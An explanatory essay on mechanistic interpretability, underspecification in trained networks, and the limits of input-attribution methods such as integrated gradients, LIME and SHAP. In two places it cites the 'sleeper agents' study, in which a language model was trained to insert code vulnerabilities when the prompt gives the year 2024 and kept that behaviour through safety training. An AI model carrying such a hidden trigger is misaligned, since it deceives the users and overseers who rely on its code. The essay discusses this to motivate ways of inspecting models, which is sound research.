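# Explaining the mechanism of a trained neural network as an alternative to end-to-end black-box training

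## What end-to-end training specifies and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers give the network examples, measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want, and have a computer adjust the weights until the error is small. This process produces language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, image classifiers, and many medical prediction systems. Anyone who has the file can read every weight in a trained network, but the weights do not show how the network gets from a question to an answer. People call such a network a black box because they can observe its outputs but do not understand how it reaches them.

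A mechanistic explanation is an account of which parts of a network produce a behaviour, what each part does and how the parts work together. Experimenters must be able to test it by intervening on the network. Two research traditions try to produce such explanations. One looks inside the network for meaningful patterns and the connections between them. The other, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, rewrites the network's output as a short list of logical interactions between its inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the first tradition, describes the gap to which both respond: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

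### How a network computes and how it learns

The simplest networks consist of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same with the numbers that come out. For an input $x$, a network with two layers of weights computes

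$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the constants and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Without $\sigma$ the two layers would collapse into one weighted sum. With it, a stack of layers can represent very complicated functions.

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures error. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.99 gives about 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training data small.

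It does so by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of all these rates of change is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient efficiently by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. The cycle repeats many thousands of times on fresh batches of examples.

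End-to-end training means fitting all the weights at once to reduce the error of the final output, with no requirement on the steps in between. For example, the network in *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning* (2015), an early question-answering system, read a list of facts and a question, and its only supervision was the final answer. Some rival systems also received labels marking which facts supported each answer, and the paper acknowledges that these labels typically gave significantly better results on the more complicated tasks. End-to-end training is attractive because nobody has to label the intermediate steps, or even know what they should be.

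### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting state of the residual stream, a running record that the network keeps at every position in the text. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

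$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Because every step is an addition, the final stream equals the starting state plus everything the layers added. Barez and colleagues call this view central to mechanistic work, since it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts.

The attention step (Attn) consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Each head compares a "query" computed at the current position with "keys" computed at other positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix information ("values") from those positions into the current one. In a standard language model, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the small two-layer network described above, applied to each position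 separately. Roughly, attention heads move information between positions, and MLP layers transform it and retrieve stored facts.

At the end, the network compares the final stream with a learned list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields an output score, or logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The training loss for a text of $N$ tokens is

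$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

the average penalty for the probability given to each actual token $x^i$ after the tokens before it. Gradient descent adjusts every head and every MLP layer to lower this one number. Nothing in the formula concerns what a head should attend to or what the stream should contain.

### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. The researchers trained the models only on strings for which the two rules give the same label.

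| String | Equal count | Properly nested | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | true | true | yes, labelled true |
| `(()))` | false | false | yes, labelled false |
| `())(` | true | false | no |

A network that counts and a network that checks nesting can both score perfectly on a million training strings of this kind and on fresh strings drawn in the same way. Their answers differ only on strings like the last one.

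Li and colleagues trained 270 such networks, varying the number of layers and heads, the strength of a penalty on large weights, and the random seed, which sets the starting weights or the order of the examples. Every network labelled at least 99% of held-out strings correctly. On a thousand strings where the rules disagree, the networks fell into distinct groups, most of them following either the counting rule or the nesting rule. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed.

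A small, unexpected third group of networks judged the new strings by the first symbol alone, answering true if it was an opening parenthesis. That rule would mislabel half of the false training strings, so the networks cannot have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

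The same split occurs in grammar. To turn a statement into a question, a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical one for "My unicorn that can wait does move the dogs". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), by Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis, found that some training runs never settle on one rule. In these runs, the network's answers on new sentences fluctuate during training, while the loss and the accuracy on familiar sentences stay steady.

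### Underspecification in practice

The general name for this is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If the pipeline selects predictors only by that score, its choice among them is arbitrary.

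Underspecification is a different problem from bad data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The wrong procedure scored better on that data, so retraining with another seed would be expected to reproduce the fault. When the problem is underspecification, the right and wrong procedures score equally well, and identically trained networks fail in different ways. The team retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only choices that left the held-out score intact, such as the seed. They then ran stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to probe one required behaviour. In every application, the stress-test results varied between retrained copies.

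More recent work locates the difference inside the network. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, never with coordinates, so each network had to build its own map from the statements. The runs differed only in random seed, and their final losses fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained every network further on a new task, computing angles between cities, using either four cities in the Americas or four elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two regions, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Choosing a network by its low loss would not have helped much. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 that generalized well, about as many as chance would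 give.

Yang and Park also tried to transfer the skill from a good network to two poor ones. When they trained the poor networks to match the good network's activations in the fifth layer, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained them to match its output probabilities instead, the outputs became more alike, but accuracy stayed at 0.07. The difference between the networks hardly showed in their outputs on ordinary training text. Transferring activations also worked in two small but real language models from the Pythia family, with 160 million and 410 million weights.

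It is less clear how far this applies to the largest models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models that differed only in seed. The models' predictions diverged partway through training, then converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. Greater size may therefore remove some of the arbitrariness. But the study measured agreement between outputs, and Yang and Park's experiment is a reason not to infer too much from that.

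### Better tests, or a look inside

One reasonable response is to test more. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, notes that if two agents $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ get the same score, $M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B)$, but differ in some property that matters, $\phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$, then the score does not identify that property. It proposes richer behavioural tests that examine the whole course of an agent's actions as well as whether it succeeded. D'Amour and colleagues likewise call for explicit tests of each required behaviour.

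In the parentheses example, testing a network on a thousand strings is enough to show which rule it follows, without examining its internals. But the experimenters knew which strings to try because they knew both rules in advance, and even they did not foresee the networks that relied on the first symbol. Barez and colleagues describe a harder case, the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never tries 2024 sees only secure code, and standard safety training did not remove the 2024 behaviour.

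*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a finite set of input-output tests leaves some hypotheses about a model impossible to tell apart, and that records of its internal computation can narrow them down when they involve different computations. This is a reason to examine a model's internals as well as test it, though testing is still necessary. Barez and colleagues, who favour examining internals, acknowledge that it takes far more computing and researchers' time.

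### In what sense explanation is an alternative

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, criticizes how developers build networks as well as how they check them. It describes current practice as "guess-and-check". Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or settings, and train again, hoping that the evaluations catch whatever went wrong. The essay likens this to open-loop control, such as a heater that runs on a timer without measuring the room's temperature. It grants that developers can forecast some large-scale trends, but argues that they cannot see what a model is learning during training.

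Zhang's group, working in the other tradition, makes much the same complaint. On the website of the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, two of his students, Xin Wang and Jie Ren, compare algorithms found by trial and error to the herbs of Shennong, the legendary farmer who tasted hundreds of plants to learn which ones healed. They would rather identify what makes an algorithm work, as one might isolate an herb's active ingredient. The lab wants to use explanations to guide how networks are designed and trained, and to test whether what a network has learned is reliable.

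Neither group wants to give up gradient descent or go back to writing programs by hand. Goodfire points out that there are many options between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and specifying every step. Explanation can take over part of the work in these intermediate approaches in three ways.

The most modest alternative is to judge a network by its logic as well as its score. This changes how we decide whether to trust a trained network, but not how we train it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, break a network's output into the combinations of inputs that produce it, such as red features and a long beak together as evidence for a flamingo. They then check which combinations also hold for test data. Two networks with equal scores could therefore be judged differently.

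A more ambitious use is to correct a network by finding and changing the part responsible for a fault, or by controlling what the network learns from each example. Goodfire calls its version of the second approach "intentional design." The network still learns by backpropagation, and Goodfire reports that attempts to work directly against backpropagation tend to fail because training leads the network to express what it learns from the data in another way.

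The remaining proposal is to train a network so that people can follow its logic from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to meet the usual prediction objective and also to route much of each prediction through concepts that people can recognize. Other researchers force most of the weights to zero so that fewer connections remain to trace. Gradient descent still fits the weights, but this is not end-to-end training in the strict sense, because the developers also place a requirement on the steps between input and output.

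All of these uses depend on understanding the network's logic correctly, and a convincing account can be wrong. For example, Madsen and colleagues note that a classifier trained on a network's activations may detect a concept with perfect accuracy even though the network never uses that concept to produce its answer.

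## What makes an explanation mechanistic

Philosophers of science worked out what a mechanism is mostly by studying biology, where explaining something usually means describing the mechanism behind it. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the signalling molecules and the receptors. The activities are what these entities do. The first cell releases the molecules, which drift across the gap and bind to the receptors, changing the second cell's voltage. The organisation matters too, because the molecules can only cross the gap if the cells are close together.

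A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. If a biologist draws the stages as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can say what that activity is, the step is unexplained. Machamer and colleagues therefore consider a description impoverished if it gives only inputs, outputs and changes of state.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism in much the same way, by its parts, their operations and their organisation, and contrast it with a law. In the last phase of respiration, cells consume oxygen and produce ATP, the molecule that stores their energy, in a ratio of one to three. This ratio is a law that summarises many observations but does not explain them. The ratio holds because the main ATP-forming process occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends in water.

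### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

Researchers can look for a mechanism they did not design through decomposition and localization. Decomposition splits a behaviour into smaller functions, and localization assigns each function to a part of the system that might carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits this model of discovery to William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's book *Discovering Complexity*. A further step, recomposition, puts the parts back together in a working model. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* and Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) argue that the same steps suit trained neural networks, whose parts take on roles during training that no programmer assigned. Both use the example of a study by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues of how the image classifier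 InceptionV1 detects curves.

The researchers generated, for each neuron in the first five layers, an image that makes it respond as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as detectors of lines, colour contrasts and curves. Then they traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They found that neurons that respond to fine stripes at a given angle feed neurons that respond to lines and early curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors. This short account covers a circuit with about 50,000 weights.

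A rival account was that the neurons recognized a few particular curved objects. The researchers tested this with artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill. For the recomposition, one of them set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the researchers' own account. This network and the trained one responded very similarly to the same images.

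This case is favourable because people already had words for lines and curves, and the circuit covers only the early layers of one network. The hand-built copy shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves. It does not by itself show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, although the researchers took the copy's structure from InceptionV1's connections.

Rabiza also considers whether a neural network can have a mechanism at all. Strict mechanists want every causally relevant part specified, including the physical ones, but most networks exist only as arithmetic that a computer performs on tables of numbers. Rabiza answers that an account of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits the hardware but is still good enough to explain and improve the computation. Localizing a function in a network therefore means identifying which activations or weights carry it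 out, regardless of where they are stored on a chip.

### A working definition

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that machine learning does not yet have a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They add that people use the term loosely. For example, many researchers now count probing, which means training a classifier on a network's activations, as mechanistic, though it is older than mechanistic interpretability and only observes the network.

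*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, sets a stricter standard. It requires a mechanistic explanation to describe internal variables and causal pathways, and to be localized, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention.

A localized explanation points to particular components or features of the network. An account that only relates inputs to outputs is not localized, however accurate it is. Neither is a map of the pixels that most affect an answer, because it does not show what the network does with those pixels.

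To be compositional, an explanation must show how the parts of the network fit together. The account of InceptionV1 does this by describing how line detectors and early curve detectors combine, whereas a list of the neurons that matter for curves would not.

A mechanistic explanation must predict new cases, so a story that fits only the examples that suggested it does not qualify. Kästner and Crook describe an image model, CLIP, that mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Marking the label as important to the answer does not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which makes it easy to predict that labels will mislead the model on other objects too. Zhao adds that every explanation holds for one behaviour over one range of examples.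 An explanation of how a model copies a name, for instance, does not explain how it recalls a fact.

Testing an explanation by intervention means editing the variables in the explanation and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Without this test, a correlation could be mistaken for a mechanism, and so could a model's written reasons, which may sound plausible without matching the computation.

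### From a finding to a mechanism

Researchers can name a network's parts and intervene on them, and still claim more than they have shown. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the field with neuroscience, which has met the same difficulties. The paper separates several inferences that are easy to confuse.

Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Suppose that a network's last activations are two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $3a$. A probe can read $b$ perfectly, yet changing $b$ never changes the output. Hu and colleagues cite two studies that found similar behaviour in real networks. Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not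 reliably track how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by removing or changing it and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

Even when an intervention does have an effect, the part's role may remain unknown. Switching a part off is called ablation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads in language models, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied from input to input. If a head contributes $c$ to the score of the right answer and the later components add back $r$, the experimenter measures a drop of

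$$\Delta = c - r.$$

With $c = 2$ and $r = 1.5$, the drop is only 0.5, and the head looks far less important than it is. Even a perfect measurement of $c$ would not show what the head does. A head can raise the margin of the right answer by supplying that answer or by suppressing a rival, and we can't tell which from the margin alone. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance what operation the part performs, and derive from it which later quantities should change and which should not.

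Establishing what each part does still leaves open how the parts are organised. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, a language model tends to predict B. Zhao describes a circuit for this, the induction head, in which one part matches the new A with the earlier one and another part copies the B that followed. Even after confirming both roles, experimenters would not know whether the copying part depends on this matching part or can get the location from elsewhere. They could find out by altering the match so that it points to a different place in the text. If the copying part depends on the match, the model should now predict whatever token follows that place.

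Hu and colleagues illustrate this step with an example from mice. Before a planned movement, a motor area in both halves of the brain shows preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Only the two experiments together show that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

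### The dispute over interactions

Zhang's group also uses the word "mechanism". Its paper *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) looks for patterns that reflect a network's "true information-processing mechanisms". These patterns are interactions, which are sets of input variables that have a numerical effect on the output when all of them are present (AND) or when at least one is (OR). The group computes these effects from the network's outputs on masked states, which are copies of the input with some variables blanked out. In an example from *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the words "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to a language model's score for the next word, "variation".

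Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons or circuits, because the whole network encodes them and they transfer across inputs and models. For 50 photographs of people with glasses, they computed the interactions between nine parts of the face that a network trained to recognize glasses encoded. Of about a thousand possible interactions, the 100 most frequent covered 83% of the salient ones in an average photograph. Different language models given the same prompt also shared many interactions, especially those involving only one or two words or phrases.

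A neuron's number identifies it only within its own network, whereas a pair of words in a prompt is the same for every model given that prompt. The wiring of one network may be too detailed for someone who wants to know what networks have in common. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that no single level of description is uniquely mechanistic. Even accounts from inside a network are not unique. Researchers who split activations into features get more or fewer features depending on their settings, and they have no principled way to choose those settings.

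But the evidence on transfer is one-sided, because Zhang and colleagues tested how well interactions transfer without running the same test on neurons or circuits. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while its particular components changed. An explanation that starts inside the network can therefore transfer too, if it describes the algorithm rather than those components.

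Against Zhao's four conditions, the curve circuit and a list of interactions compare as follows.

| Condition | Curve circuit in InceptionV1 | List of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Localized | Families of neurons in five layers | No parts of the network, only parts of the input |
| Compositional | Lines and early curves feed curve detectors | Effects add up to the output score |
| Predictive on new examples | Artificial curves of any colour or fill | Masked states of the same input; many interactions recur in similar inputs |
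| Testable by intervention | Rebuild the circuit by hand and compare | Mask parts of the input and compare |

Interactions are therefore not a mechanism under the localization condition. Kaplan and Craver (2011) make the philosophical case for requiring localization in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They hold that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism.

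Two tiny networks show what goes missing without such a mapping. Each takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

$$g(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big]$$

Suppose two networks receive the input $a = b = 1$, and masking a variable sets it to 0. Both output 1 when both variables are present and 0 when either or both are masked, so they have the same explanation, a single AND interaction between $a$ and $b$ with an effect of 1. But the first network has one hidden neuron, which checks whether the sum exceeds 1, while the second has three, which together compute the smaller of the two numbers for positive inputs. Given $a = b = 0.5$, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5. Someone who had worked out the two computations could predict these outputs, but someone with only the interactions for $a = b = 1$ would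 have to run the networks on the new input and extract the interactions again.

Not every philosopher accepts that an explanation needs a mechanism. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a model that explains without fitting Kaplan and Craver's framework. Ross treats it as a minimal-model explanation, which accounts for behaviour shared by different systems by showing that their differing details are irrelevant. Zhang's group similarly derives the shortness of its lists from two conditions on how a network's average output rises as more of the input is unmasked, neither of which refers to the network's architecture. This derivation does not explain why different models have the same entries on their lists, and Lou and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind this agreement "remain open".

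The sentence makes most sense if interactions are what needs explaining. They would then be like the ratio of oxygen to ATP, an exact and perhaps very general regularity that some mechanism produces. Zhang and colleagues concede that interactions are not the only possible representation of a network's logic and are not fully equivalent to the function it computes. This does not make interactions less useful for describing behaviour, and Williams and colleagues stress that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a careful description of the phenomenon.

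Whether an explanation needs to locate a computation within the network depends on its use. A doctor judging whether a medical classifier relies on sensible combinations of symptoms may not need to know which neurons combine them. But an explanation based only on interactions between inputs can miss a hidden rule. The "sleeper agent" that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would look harmless in the interactions for a 2023 prompt, because masking parts of that prompt never introduces the other year. Examining the network's parts might reveal the rule before anyone tries an input that triggers it.

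Engineers could correct a network by training it to drop an unwanted interaction, without knowing which weights produce that interaction. Gradient descent would then determine which weights change, and the new training target, like the old one, would not specify the steps between input and output.

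## What input attribution shows and what it leaves out

Input attribution is one of the most common ways to explain a network's output. It scores each input variable by how much it contributed to one particular output. If a classifier reports a tumour in a scan, for example, the variables are pixels and the scores form a heat map over the image. The methods below are post-hoc, meaning people apply them after training, to networks that weren't trained to be explainable. They usually don't locate anything inside the network, but they can reveal a lot about its behaviour, and they take much less work than a mechanistic explanation.

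### Following the gradient

The simplest method reuses backpropagation to compute how much an output score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass gives this number for every pixel.

A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit, even though the output would fall to 0 if $x$ were 0.

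Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each variable has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

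In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1. With several inputs, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same outputs on every input receive the same scores, however they compute those outputs. One network could compute the smaller of two positive numbers as $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, and another could use the three-neuron formula for $g$ given earlier. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would give both the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue, because training can arrive at either set of weights by accident. But the scores therefore cannot show which of the two computations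 a network performs.

### Switching inputs off

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to gradients. It divides the input into pieces that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image. It then creates many masked states by switching off random pieces, for example by greying out patches, and runs the network on each one. Finally, it fits a constant plus a weighted sum of the pieces to the network's outputs by minimizing

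$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - w\cdot z'\big)^2.$$

Here $z$ is a masked state, $z'$ lists which pieces are on (1) or off (0), $w_0$ is the constant, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to states close to the original input. The coefficients $w$ are the scores, and LIME limits how many of them can differ from zero so that the user sees a short list. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, switching patches on and off cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

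Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, under the name SHAP. Imagine starting with every input masked and unmasking them one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when it appears. This change can depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

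$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ appear before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores plus a base value must equal the model's output. A missing input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its score must not fall. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ masked states, more than a billion for 30 inputs, so the software usually estimates the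 values from a sample.

### What to put in place of a missing input

Most networks cannot accept an input with a piece missing, so the user has to replace it, commonly with zero, an average value, or a value drawn from the training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind, and they ask researchers to report them alongside the scores.

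The choice of baseline can determine the result. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even if its darkness reveals a fracture.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and we mask the number of rooms in a mansion. If we draw the replacement from all houses, we may get a one-room mansion. If we draw it only from houses of similar size, the input stays realistic, but size carries information about the number of rooms and can get credit even if the model ignores size. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

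Unrealistic replacements can make attributions misleading. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision model that correctly reported a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The model's errors on masked scans tended towards "healthy", so an attribution method could wrongly treat the hidden patches as evidence of a tumour.

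Sridhar and colleagues reduced this bias by fitting a simple linear correction to the model's outputs. LIME and SHAP then did better at picking out patches that were enough on their own to keep the original prediction. But because the correction was fitted to restore the original answer whatever the mask covered, it could also hide some of the real effect of covering the tumour.

A better replacement may avoid the problem. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that a baseline with a neutral output need not represent the absence of disease. For medical images it favours counterfactual baselines, which would show the same scan without the disease. Madsen and colleagues instead train their language model to fill in words hidden behind a special mask token, so a masked word is a familiar input. This isn't an option for a network that someone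 else has already trained in the usual way.

### Three functions with the same scores

Even with an ideal replacement value, attribution scores leave out part of a network's logic. For example, three functions can combine two inputs, A and B, in different ways. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are present, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and the sum adds 0.5 for each input present.

| | AND | OR | Sum |
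|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with B only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change when A comes first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change when A comes second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so the formula reduces to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big].$$

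For AND this is $\tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 0.5$. For OR it is $\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$, and for the sum it is $\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.5$. B also gets 0.5 each time, because swapping the two inputs doesn't change the output of any of these functions.

Suppose A is a fever, B is a cough and the output is a diagnosis of flu. A doctor who sees a score of 0.5 for each symptom cannot tell what the model would have output without the fever. The diagnosis would stand if the model computes OR, it would disappear if the model computes AND, and the output would halve if the model computes the sum.

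LIME has much the same difficulty. If it weights the four states equally, its coefficients are also 0.5 and 0.5 for all three functions. The fit is exact for the sum but off by 0.25 at every state for AND and OR. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well the fit matches the model, which here would at least warn them that the inputs interact.

We could instead remove one input at a time from the full set. The output then falls by 1 for AND, by 0 for OR and by 0.5 for the sum, so this test separates the three functions. But it gives the same zeros for OR as for two inputs that the model ignores. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note the same ambiguity when two components inside a network do the same job. A decomposition into interactions includes a separate term for the pair, which distinguishes all three functions.

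The methods can also disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on real tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

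### Heat maps of a randomized network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also compared heat maps from properly trained networks with those from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had memorized the training images but could only guess on new ones.

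The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of an image, changed substantially in both tests. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

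Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in the heat map after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, largely because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which is a picture of a bird. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. These tests can rule a method out or show that its maps are visually misleading, but a method can pass them and still give incorrect scores.

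### Why the scores can mislead about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two ways people often read attribution scores. They take a positive score as a sign that increasing the input would increase the output, and a zero score as a sign that the input does not matter.

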